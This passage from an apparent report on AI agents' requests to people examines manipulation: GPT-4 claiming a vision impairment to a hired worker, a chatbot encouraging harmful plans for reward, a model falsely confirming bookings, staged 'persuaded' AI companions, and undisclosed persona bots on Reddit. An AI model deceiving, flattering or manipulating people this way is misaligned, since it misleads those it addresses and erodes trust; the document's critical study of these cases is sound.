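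A stated price doesn't guarantee payment, though. One of the researchers who studied RentAHuman applied for a small job and included proof that they had already done it. The requester neither accepted the application nor paid them, but still got the work.

Paid workers may also not know what their work is for. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares this to a heist film in which only the leader knows the whole plan. An agent could divide a harmful project into errands that each seem innocent. Krook gives a harmless example of an actual job from RentAHuman, in which somebody was to meet a man named David outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. It was posted as a "quick and easy task" with no reason given. Most errands are probably just as innocent, but the posting for a harmful one would look much the same to the worker.

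A hired worker may ask about the purpose of a task and get a false answer. In a safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in 2023, the model sought help from a worker on an online marketplace. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then helped. The test shows that a model could invent a reason suited to the question, and that payment did not protect the worker from being misled. It doesn't show how often models lied to workers in ordinary use, because researchers had set up the test and assisted the model.

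### Costs to the people who receive requests

Personal address gets people to respond, so criminals can use it as well as researchers and charities. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of people clicked a link in deceptive emails that a language model had personalised, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary junk mail. With only 101 participants, the experiment can't establish that the model was as good as the experts, but the gap between personalised and ordinary messages is too large to attribute to chance. Clicking a link is only the first step towards losing money.

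People therefore have good reason to be wary of a stranger who seems to know their work, but this wariness also affects honest strangers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people a year write sincere thank-you notes to programmers, and that software starts sending 300 more that look the same. A programmer who opens one of these notes then has a one-in-four chance of reading something a person meant. Nobody has measured how far such messages have lowered trust in real ones. Scott and Edwards found no sign that word processors had weakened personalised letters, which is some evidence against such a loss of trust, though word processors could not write a different compliment for each recipient.

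Requests from agents take up people's attention, but the total burden is hard to measure. When people write their own requests, the time it takes limits how many they send. An agent can send hundreds of messages for almost nothing, while each recipient still has to read the message or at least decide to delete it. The studies of AI interviews measured some of this burden, in minutes spent, shorter answers and people who left, but only among people who had agreed to take part, not among those who never asked to hear from a machine.

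Some evidence suggests that one request can make people less willing to help with the next. Many of the Germans who had enjoyed an AI interview said they would prefer an ordinary survey for the next round, though they might have accepted another interview if asked. Requests on MovieLens may also have reduced unprompted tagging, but that evidence was fragile. Neither study tested whether a machine's request makes people less willing to help somebody else, which is what Savage and colleagues feared. To test this, researchers could send a machine-written compliment to a random half of a group who had agreed to occasional unannounced messages. A week later, a person unconnected to the message would ask everyone in the group for a small favour.

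## When rapport becomes manipulation

Even an honest compliment from a machine takes a little of the recipient's attention. Whether it is also manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers have not agreed on. They usually contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the example of a car dealer who wants her staff to work late. She can persuade them by pointing out that customers shop later in summer, or by offering overtime pay, because they can consider what she says and decide for themselves. Threatening to fire anyone who goes home would be coercion. She would be manipulating them if she got them to stay by interfering with how they make up their minds.

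A friendly remark is neither an argument nor a threat, so it doesn't fit neatly under rational persuasion or coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics commonly called manipulative, and the first is charming someone into wanting to please you. But the entry also warns against defining manipulation as any influence other than rational persuasion and coercion. On that definition, if all manipulation were wrong, only rational persuasion would ever be acceptable, and few people believe that.

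Some flattering requests are easy to judge. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) recalls an email saying that one of his publications on manipulation was in line for a "Best Researcher Award" and asking him to submit a profile through a link. He did not click the link. The main definitions disagree about harder cases, such as a compliment on a stranger's holiday photograph.

### Four definitions

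Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator changes how someone decides without their awareness, or by defeating the assumptions people normally rely on to notice such influence. Suppose a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. One group of friends keeps showing him fine martinis until he has one. Another group hears that he plans to spend the evening drinking and posts articles about alcohol and weight gain where he will see them, and he stays sober. The second group led him to the better choice, but Susser and colleagues say only that group manipulated him, because he could see what the first group was doing and take it into account.

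Guilt trips are the best-known counterexample to Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is always hidden. In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip. She knows what he is doing, yet many people would call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that a person in her position either could not resist, and so was coerced, or could have resisted but acted on a bad reason. This reply seems inadequate, since pressing a bad reason on someone because it will work is close to what many people mean by manipulation.

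Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects more generally that if manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it, so whether his conduct counts as manipulation depends on how alert she is. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to succeed. On this view, the salesman used a manipulative practice even though the alert customer was not manipulated.

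In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed a different account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential. He treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. This explains what lies, temptations and guilt trips have in common. It also implies that a neighbour who frightens people about a flood manipulates them if she has made the flood up, but not if she expects it. According to Sunstein, Noggle has since extended the account to pressure, on the grounds that someone who gives in to it mistakes a small drawback for a large one.

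The articles about alcohol are a counterexample to the 1996 version. The friends who posted them gave the drinker true beliefs and a sensible desire, but he might well feel manipulated if he learned why they had done it.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counted an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. His 2025 definitions refer to influence that does not respect this capacity, and he doubts that any single definition covers every case. His approach has the advantage of allowing for degrees. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case of manipulation, and a vivid sales talk about a mortgage a borderline one. The approach also explains why people feel betrayed after being manipulated, since they never had a fair chance to decide.

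However, some decisions shouldn't depend on deliberation alone. Sunstein describes a girl who cries because her mother won't come to the school play. The tears affect the mother's feelings, but if they are sincere, she also learns from them how much the play matters, so he concludes that the girl may not be manipulating her. The opposite problem arises when someone manipulates people who deliberate carefully. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture so that religious voters will think he is like them. They draw a sensible conclusion from what he has led them to believe. His interest matching works through their reasoning. Sunstein's later wording handles this case better, because someone who feeds false information to careful reasoners hardly respects their reasoning.

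Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. For example, the makers of a meditation app might send reminders because they show users why meditating is worthwhile, or because they increase use of the app, whether or not they show this. The makers are manipulating users only in the second case. This definition covers open guilt trips, because whether an act is manipulative depends on the influencer's conduct, not the victim's alertness. It also covers much of ordinary life, including many sales and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, so on his definition a compliment can be manipulative without being objectionable.

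These definitions were written mainly to cover influence by humans. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that a definition for AI systems might use. Incentive means training rewards the system for changing people in a certain way. Intent means the system behaves as if it were pursuing that change. Covertness means people are unaware of how the system is trying to affect them, and harm means they end up worse off. Carroll and colleagues suggest calling a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing such an incentive intentionally and covertly, whether or not it harms anyone.

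### The nine tactics

The table applies the four general definitions to the tactics of the 2019 Instagram system, assuming that the message openly comes from a program and that a person chose the tactic. "Yes" means the tactic counts as manipulative under that definition. Many of these judgments are open to dispute.

| Tactic | Hidden influence | Trickery | Too little reflection | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
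| Help request: "Could you help me?" | No | No | No | No |
| Logical justification, true: "Your answer will help train software" | No | No | No | No |
| Answer attempt: "Is it Rome?" | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Content compliment that fits the picture | No | No | No | Yes |
| Expertise compliment based on one picture | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Valence matching: "Wow!" | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
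| Interest matching: "I love visiting statues!" | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Logical justification, false: "I would like to visit this place" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time scarcity with an invented deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random justification: "I need new jeans" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A plain request for help gives the person a reason to answer, which is that somebody needs the answer. A true account of what the answer is for also gives them a reason. Asking "Is it Rome?" makes replying easier, but the 2019 program picked its guesses at random from a list, so the question could suggest a belief that nobody held. A compliment that fits the picture is true, and its purpose is fairly obvious. It fails only Klenk's test, because a statue's beauty doesn't give someone a reason to tell a stranger where it stands.

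An invented deadline gives people a false belief about what will happen if they wait. The deadline in the Instagram trial was partly real, because the researchers stopped counting replies after 24 hours. But an answer on the second day would have been just as useful for training software, and people who hurried to reply would probably have wanted to know that.

The random justification is also false, since the program doesn't need jeans. Even if it were true, it could work only on people who didn't stop to think about it. The trial gave no evidence that it worked, so in Susser and colleagues' terms it was attempted manipulation and may not have manipulated anyone.

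If a contextual bandit picks the tactic, every row in the last column becomes "yes" on Klenk's definition, because the bandit would choose the true reason whether or not it revealed anything. Gorin likewise argues that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons. He imagines a man who gives his cousin the best arguments against God's existence because he expects them to drive the cousin to suicide and leave him an inheritance. Still, a photographer who receives a true and relevant reason has little to complain about, however the program chose it. A designer can also meet Klenk's test by letting the bandit choose only from informative options.

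Only two of Carroll and colleagues' four marks of manipulation, covertness and harm, vary from one tactic to the next. The other two, incentive and intent, belong to the system that chooses the tactic, so they are the same in every row. The 2019 program, for example, had an incentive to get replies whichever sentence it sent.

### The argument over "I love visiting statues!"

A program that has identified itself as one writes "I love visiting statues!" and asks where a picture was taken. Its defenders can call this ordinary politeness, like writing "Dear" to a stranger or telling a host that dinner was delicious. Sunstein thinks it would be "pretty rigid" to condemn someone for complimenting a spouse who isn't looking especially good. The defenders can add that the favour is small, because naming a place takes seconds and anyone can ignore a comment. They can also say that the remark deceives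 nobody, because readers know that programs don't go on holiday.

The trial is hard to square with the defence that claiming a shared interest is only an empty polite formula, because the claim brought far more informative replies than the plain question did. This doesn't prove that people believed the claim, since a word like "please" may also help without conveying any information. But if the claim works only as politeness, an honest polite phrase such as "Thank you for sharing this picture" should work about as well, and the operator would lose nothing by using it. If the honest phrase works much less well, people were probably responding to the content of the false claim.

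White lies between people also differ from this one because they are usually meant to benefit the listener, as when someone praises a dull dinner to spare the cook's feelings. The program makes its claim to get an answer, which benefits its own side.

Refusing is easy, but the request appears as a public comment under the person's own picture, where ignoring a friendly remark can look rude to their followers. On Noggle's later account, a person who replied only to avoid looking rude would be giving in to a small drawback as though it were a large one. A private message would remove most of the pressure.

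Disclosing that a program is speaking is a stronger defence, but it doesn't tell people that the program picked this sentence from nine options using their follower count and the tone of their caption. Scholars disagree about how much someone trying to influence others must explain. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also describe the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because anyone can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated. By the same standard, a program need not explain that a compliment is meant to please, but it should disclose things people wouldn't guess, such as that it has a file on what persuades them.

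Critics also object to machine praise even when it is accurate. "What a great statue!" makes a claim about the statue and expresses the speaker's pleasure in it. The claim may be correct, but the 2019 software took no pleasure in anything. It produced the sentence because workers had written similar ones about similar pictures. Whether more advanced systems could have feelings is disputed. Even if they can, a language model that has never visited a statue can't truthfully say that it loves visiting statues.

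Praise can be sincere even when the person giving it wants something. A colleague may admire someone's work and mention it when she needs help because she knows it will please them. She is sincere because she would hold the same opinion if she needed nothing, and would have kept quiet if the work were poor. Once the picker had chosen a compliment, the Instagram software praised whatever was in the picture, and sometimes things that weren't in it. An operator could improve on this by having a separate model judge each picture before any request is planned, and allowing compliments only for the best. The praise would still express no pleasure, but the photographer would learn that the picture had been judged one of the best.

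Scale strengthens the critics' case. Suppose each reply takes 30 seconds. One person who tells ten false stories to get directions takes five minutes of other people's time. A program that collects 100,000 answers this way takes more than 800 hours. The program can also learn which sentences work on which kinds of people from far more attempts than a human flatterer could make, while each recipient sees only one.

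Some influence is unavoidable, but people are still responsible for the influence they choose. Defenders might reply that every request needs some wording, and every wording has some effect, so there can be no harm in choosing the one that works best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

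The critics have the stronger argument about machines that claim to share a person's interests, because the claim is false and an honest phrase could replace it. Even so, a single such claim is a trivial wrong. The critics' case against accurate compliments is weaker and depends mostly on scale and on what the program conceals about its choice of compliment.

### Whether a machine can manipulate

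Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. Accidents and natural causes affect people's decisions all the time, but nobody feels controlled by them. A program that picks the sentence with the highest expected reward doesn't obviously intend anything, so it might seem that machines can't manipulate.

This hardly matters for the 2019 system, because people supplied the intentions. Park and colleagues wrote the list of tactics, including the irrelevant reason, and used the program to carry out their plan, so any manipulation was theirs.

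Intention is harder to find when nobody chose the tactic. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through, though no developer had asked it to. Carroll and colleagues' "as if" test is useful in such cases, and one way to apply it is to check whether the behaviour follows the reward. The therapy chatbot encouraged harmful plans only from users who would reward it for doing so, whereas a system that had failed to learn good advice would have failed with everyone. This selectivity is good evidence that the chatbot's behaviour was directed at getting the reward, whether or not it had anything like a conscious plan.

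In 2021 Klenk questioned whether machines can avoid manipulating people. He argued that most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone reasons, so they could hardly aim to reveal reasons to anybody. This was a fair point about video recommendation software, but current language models can explain why a request matters and answer questions about it. That ability doesn't determine how they choose what to write, though. A model rewarded only for getting replies will give reasons when they bring replies and learn to write something else when they don't.

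Even if a machine can't be blamed, its operators can. Susser and colleagues' idea of a manipulative practice depends on what a reasonable person should expect, not on what anyone meant by a particular sentence. A company that rewards a language model for getting replies, gives it people's personal profiles and never checks its messages should expect some of them to be manipulative. The company is at least negligent, even if it foresaw none of the sentences. Similarly, Sage is responsible for its agents' thank-you emails, though nobody there wrote them.

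Several organisations may share the responsibility. A developer that trained a model to please people knows more about how it behaves than a charity that rents it to write appeals, but only the charity knows whether the deadline in its appeal is real. Each should answer for the harm it could have foreseen and prevented. Nobody is to blame for the rest, as with any new technology, but there is less of it than people imply when they say "the algorithm did it".

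### An AI that pretended to be persuaded

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a tactic that would be hard to carry out without machines. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site to chat about healthy eating with an AI persuader. For three-quarters of them, the chat also included a second AI, called "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'", which appeared to be another target of the persuasion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the messages for both AIs.

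Yuu began by raising doubts. In two of the groups, the software switched Yuu's instructions at the third of five turns, and Yuu started to agree. In a third group, Yuu never agreed. Sasaki and Inaba also tested whether it helped to build rapport first. In two of the groups with Yuu, it had a friendly five-turn chat with the participant before the persuader arrived. Yuu's instructions were to talk about itself, show empathy and ask questions so that the participant would like it, and not to reveal that persuasion would follow. In one chat about tidying up, Yuu said that it often let things pile up on its desk.

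Each group had 120 people. They rated their eating habits from 1 to 5 before the conversation, and afterwards they rated how they would like to eat. The table compares each group's average change with that of people who faced the persuader alone, calculated from the differences that Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Who took part besides the persuader | Change compared with persuader alone |
|---|---|
| Yuu, who agreed, after a friendly chat | +0.27 |
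| Yuu, who agreed, without a chat | −0.16 |
| Yuu, who never agreed, after a friendly chat | −0.36 |

Sasaki and Inaba conclude that people conform to an AI that gives in. Among people who had chatted with Yuu, those who then saw it agree changed 0.63 points more than those who saw it hold out. But neither version of the agreeing Yuu did reliably better than the persuader alone. The only reliable difference from the persuader alone was that a Yuu that never agreed made persuasion less effective. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that Yuu's disagreement weakens an argument than that its staged agreement strengthens it.

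After the chat, the participants also rated from memory how far they had accepted the argument at each message. Their acceptance rose sharply when Yuu gave in. But during the first two turns, while Yuu was objecting, they had been less accepting than people without a companion, so part of the rise may have been recovery from the doubts Yuu had raised. Before the chat, they had practised judging whether an AI had accepted an argument, which may have drawn their attention to the moment when Yuu did.

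The tactic was manipulative on all four general definitions, whatever its effect. Participants could see from Yuu's name and a robot icon on the screen that it was an AI, but not that its change of mind was planned. When someone objects to an argument and then accepts it, people reasonably assume that the argument helped to persuade that person. Yuu would have agreed at the third turn however weak the persuader's case was, so its agreement was no evidence of the case's strength. The tactic therefore creates a false belief (Noggle), tricks people (Sunstein) and is careless about reasons (Klenk). It also meets Carroll and colleagues' test, because Yuu's instructions explicitly gave it the aim of helping the persuader.

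However, Sunstein argues that truthfully telling people what most others do need not be manipulative, because it can be sensible to consider this. An honest version of Yuu is therefore possible. The second AI could assess each argument without being told when to agree, and report its opinion even if the persuader had failed to convince it. Its agreement would then provide some information, at least about how a language model assesses the argument.

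Sasaki and Inaba suggest using persuaded companions in health apps, online learning, marketing and public campaigns. In a charity appeal, the companion could be a second account that hesitates and then announces that it has decided to give. The operator would be using false social proof, even if both accounts were labelled as bots.

### Good causes and vulnerable people

Yuu was promoting regular, balanced meals, which are good for most people. A benefit like this can help justify a manipulative tactic, but the tactic is still manipulative. Susser and colleagues make this point with the articles about alcohol, and add that even justified manipulation does a harm that has to be weighed against the benefits. Sunstein also thinks manipulation may be justified when it helps a person who desperately wants to quit smoking. The smoker might even agree to it in advance, by asking a friend or an app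 to use every trick they can.

Requests for help can seldom rely on this defence, because the benefit usually goes to the person asking. The photographer who names a statue gains nothing directly from better image software. According to Sunstein, the welfare objection to manipulation rests on the idea that people generally know best what is good for them. A stranger's program is especially ill-placed to overrule them about how to spend an afternoon, since it has little information about what else they have to do.

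Charities have a stronger case, since the money may save lives. Many people would find it hard to condemn a false story that raised enough to prevent a death when no honest appeal could. But an operator would have to show that honest appeals fail, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that supplying facts persuades people effectively. A charity also depends on donors' trust, so a discovered lie may hurt its later appeals and other charities.

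The same words can also be worse when the sender aims them at someone's weakness. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how the company could tell when teenagers as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook said it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. Susser and colleagues argue that such targeting makes manipulation worse because the influence is more likely to work and harder to resist, though hidden influence can be manipulative without it.

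A system that asks for help could come to target vulnerable people without anyone planning it. The Instagram picker had access to each person's follower count. If people with few followers were lonelier and answered flattery more often, a picker trained on live replies would learn to flatter them, and its operator would see only a higher response rate. To guard against this, the operator can withhold such information from the picker and compare the tactics the picker uses on different groups.

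Machines should still ask lonely or elderly people for help, since many of them know things that nobody else does, and being asked can be a pleasure. The concern is with choosing a tactic because of a person's weakness. An honest question about an old photograph is no more manipulative when the person who took it is lonely, though the operator should take more care to limit how many questions follow.

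### Questions to ask about a request

Because philosophers can't agree on a definition, Barnhill has proposed asking questions about each influence instead. Among other things, she asks whether it is hidden, whether it plays on a weakness and whether any emotion it produces suits the context. Five questions cover most of what matters when a machine asks for help:

- Is everything in the request true, including what it implies?
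- Would it still work if the person knew how and why the system had chosen it?
- Does the added text bear on whether to help?
- Can the person refuse easily, without embarrassment or repeated reminders?
- Who gains if the person agrees?

The answers often conflict, as these examples show. The ride-hailing company Uber has told drivers who were about to stop work things like "you're $10 away from making $330!" These are, in effect, requests from software to keep working.

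| Request | True? | Survives explanation? | Bears on the decision? | Easy to refuse? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment that fits the picture | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | The asker |
| "I love visiting statues!" from a declared program | No | Unclear | Barely | Yes | The asker |
| Uber's message about $330 | Yes | Perhaps not | Barely | Fairly | Uber and the driver |
| Yuu's planned agreement | No | No | It seems to | Yes | The participant, perhaps |
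| A true reason, sent in ten reminders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The asker |

Uber's message shows why truth isn't enough. The figure may be accurate, but $330 is an arbitrary target, and the message works because people dislike stopping just short of a goal. A driver deciding whether to go home would do better to know what the next hour is likely to pay. Yuu's agreement, by contrast, seemed highly relevant and would have been if it were real, which made the falsehood worse.

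Falsehood and reliance on concealment are the most serious faults, because the person can't allow for them. Irrelevant text, such as an accurate compliment, matters little if the person can see its purpose and ignore it. Difficulty in refusing can spoil an otherwise faultless request, since by the tenth reminder the person may be answering to make the messages stop. Who benefits doesn't excuse the other faults, but it does affect how closely to look for them, because an operator who keeps all the benefit has the most reason to overlook them.

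An operator can test whether people object to a tactic once it is explained to them, but the average result can mislead. If 95 people in 100 don't mind and five feel used, the tactic passes on average, but those five may be the people whose weakness the system had found.

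## What consent, research ethics and law require

The people a program asks for help have protections besides the operator's own tests. Ethics boards review academic studies, some laws forbid deception, and platforms can remove automated accounts. The Instagram system that learned from replies is a useful first case because it questioned hundreds of thousands of strangers and its designers took some care over how it treated them.

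Stanford University's institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research on people, approved the study by Krishna and colleagues through an expedited review. They report that the system posted a question only after paid workers had screened it. Its usual introduction, "We are a computer science research project", also appeared in the account's biography. After 48 hours, the system sent a direct message to everyone it had asked, whether or not they had replied. In the message, the researchers said the answers would help an AI agent recognise things in pictures, promised not to publish the person's picture or answer, and offered to leave the answer out of the study if the person wrote back.

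People who answered therefore knew that researchers were asking, and could learn later what their answers were for. But nobody could consent beforehand. Their part in the study began when the system commented on their picture, and it used whatever they did next as data, even if they didn't reply. The later message offered to discard a person's "response", so people who had ignored the question had no obvious way to withdraw.

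The opening line also named a research project without mentioning a machine, so a photographer could have assumed a student was writing. Only the later message mentioned the AI, and some people probably never saw that message because Instagram puts messages from strangers in a separate folder. Anyone who missed it stayed in the study by default. The paid workers, by contrast, learned the full purpose before they started.

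The promise about publication is not entirely clear, because Krishna and colleagues write that they deposited anonymised images and text in a public archive, but also that their ethics board's guidelines prevent them from releasing users' images.

Asking permission first would have been awkward, because people would have needed longer to answer the request than to answer the question about a bird. US federal research rules let a review board waive advance consent if the risk is minimal, the study isn't practicable without the waiver, people's rights and welfare don't suffer, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. A plain, honest question about a bird fits these conditions fairly well, but a question with a false compliment fits them less well, because researchers who informed people honestly would have to tell them that the compliment about their photograph was false.

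### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers posted them for several months, until they told the moderators in March 2025. They started with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The other 13 kept posting, and the moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments.

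The moderators published the details in CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). One language model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and another used these guesses to tailor its argument. Some comments came from invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The bots were meant to change people's minds, not to obtain a favour, but they used personal address and made-up experience to do it. These falsehoods are more serious than "I love visiting statues!" because a reader who believes a stranger's account of rape may respond with sympathy, or with a painful story of their own.

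The moderators complained that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, profiled them and broken the forum's rules. They also objected that the researchers, authorised by the ethics commission to use values-based arguments, had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people.

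The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also argued that people who have agreed to an experiment, often for pay, don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator. This last argument has some force, because an experiment with forewarned volunteers could not have shown that the comments would go unnoticed. According to iAfrica's report of the draft results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and no user had raised a suspicion that a machine wrote them.

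However, the argument shows only that the experiment was informative, not that the researchers were entitled to run it. Others have studied hidden influence with consent. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people agreed to take part and then talked to a language model with a hidden incentive, which the researchers fully disclosed at the end. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants also consented first and learned afterwards that their partner was an AI. These participants knew they were in a study, which made the experiments somewhat less realistic. The Zurich team could also have approached the moderators, who have helped other researchers. The team should have asked even though the moderators say they would have refused.

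The team's ethics approval was also weaker than it sounds. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After the moderators went public, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. Reddit removed the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

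### The Princeton-Radboud emails

In 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities studied how websites handle people's rights to see data about themselves under European and Californian law. An automated system searched popular websites for a suitable email address. According to Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* (2021), if the system rated an address as fairly likely to be right, it sent questions that openly described the study. If it rated the address as more likely to be right, it sent one or several emails from invented members of the public. If the rating was too uncertain, it sent nothing.

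The invented people asked how they would go about requesting their data, and one recipient noted in *“Questions About GDPR Data Access Process” Spam from Virginia* (2021) that the email expressly stated it was not a data request. Even so, Domain Name Wire reports that many site owners saw a veiled threat, partly because the emails ended with a timeline for replying. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* adds that nonprofits and bloggers were among the recipients, and that some feared a regulator or a lawsuit. A privacy lawyer with more than ten years' experience, quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021), would have needed to do research before answering, and wrote that many small operators would have to pay outside counsel.

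The researchers compared their method to "secret shopper" studies, in which a researcher poses as a customer to see how a business behaves. They also said they knew of no consequences for a website that ignored the email. But the recipients didn't know that, and while a secret shopper usually takes up a few minutes of a shop assistant's paid time, the email could take up a blogger's evening or lead them to pay a lawyer.

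Princeton's review board had decided that the project wasn't human subjects research, because it concerned websites' practices and didn't ask for personal information. The decision is understandable, since US rules define a human subject as somebody about whom the researcher obtains information. But that definition leaves out the work a study imposes on the people who have to reply. A system that asks people for facts about birds or opening hours could fall outside ethics review for the same reason.

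The lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, stopped the emails on 15 December 2021 and apologised three days later. The team wrote to recipients again, telling them to disregard the earlier message, and deleted all the responses by the end of the year. Deleting them was a reasonable way to make amends, but it also removed the best chance of learning how much the disguise had helped. The open version of the email began "We are researchers at Princeton University" (Princeton University, 2021). If it had drawn nearly as many useful answers as the disguised version, the invented people would have been unnecessary.

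| | Instagram, 2022 | Zurich, 2025 | Princeton-Radboud, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know researchers were involved? | Yes | No | Only with the open version |
| Cost of taking part | Seconds | Time, trust and sometimes private feelings | Possibly hours or legal fees |
| Who told people afterwards? | The researchers, by direct message | The moderators, in a public post | The researchers, by email |
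| Ethics board | Approved it | Reviewed it, with advice the team didn't fully follow | Judged it outside human subjects research |

All three teams had contacted their ethics boards, but this did not guarantee that the people approached would find the study acceptable. For studies that use language models, *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) recommends telling participants in the consent form that they will be talking to a machine, and getting explicit approval from the ethics committee for any study that hides this.

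### European law

Companies usually have no ethics board, so the law matters more for them. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, and Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and the current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system breaks the rule only if it meets every one of these conditions:

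- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

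The words "or has that effect" matter for systems that learn, because a company can't escape the rule merely by showing that it never aimed at the result. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A neighbouring rule, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it has the same threshold of significant harm. It doesn't cover loneliness unless the loneliness arises from one of these.

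Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the ban took effect, found no announced enforcement. How much harm counts as "significant" is therefore still largely untested.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and has no harm threshold. Under the consolidated text reprinted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A company that builds a bot for its own use also counts as a provider.

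The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this duty in ways that are relevant to requests for help. They aren't binding, but regulators are likely to follow them. They cover social media bots, exchanges that the machine starts, and exchanges of a single message and reply. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a vague word like "assistant". By this standard, the Instagram system's introduction would be too vague. The provider must also ensure that the system discloses what it is when asked.

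The Commission goes further for agents and says they should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Someone who runs an errand through RentAHuman would then learn who wanted it done. But Article 50(1) itself mentions only disclosing that a person is dealing with an AI, so a court might not require agents to disclose whom they are acting for.

The Act also has a large exception for systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for research. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell a machine from a human. Article 50 might therefore not apply to the Zurich bots even if someone repeated the Zurich experiment today. The Commission stresses that research ethics and data protection law still apply, so much of the oversight falls to committees like the one in Zurich, whose advice wasn't binding.

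Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks can help a platform find undisclosed bots, but people reading a comment can't see them.

### California and US federal law

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. It applies only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. A request for a free answer involves none of these. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

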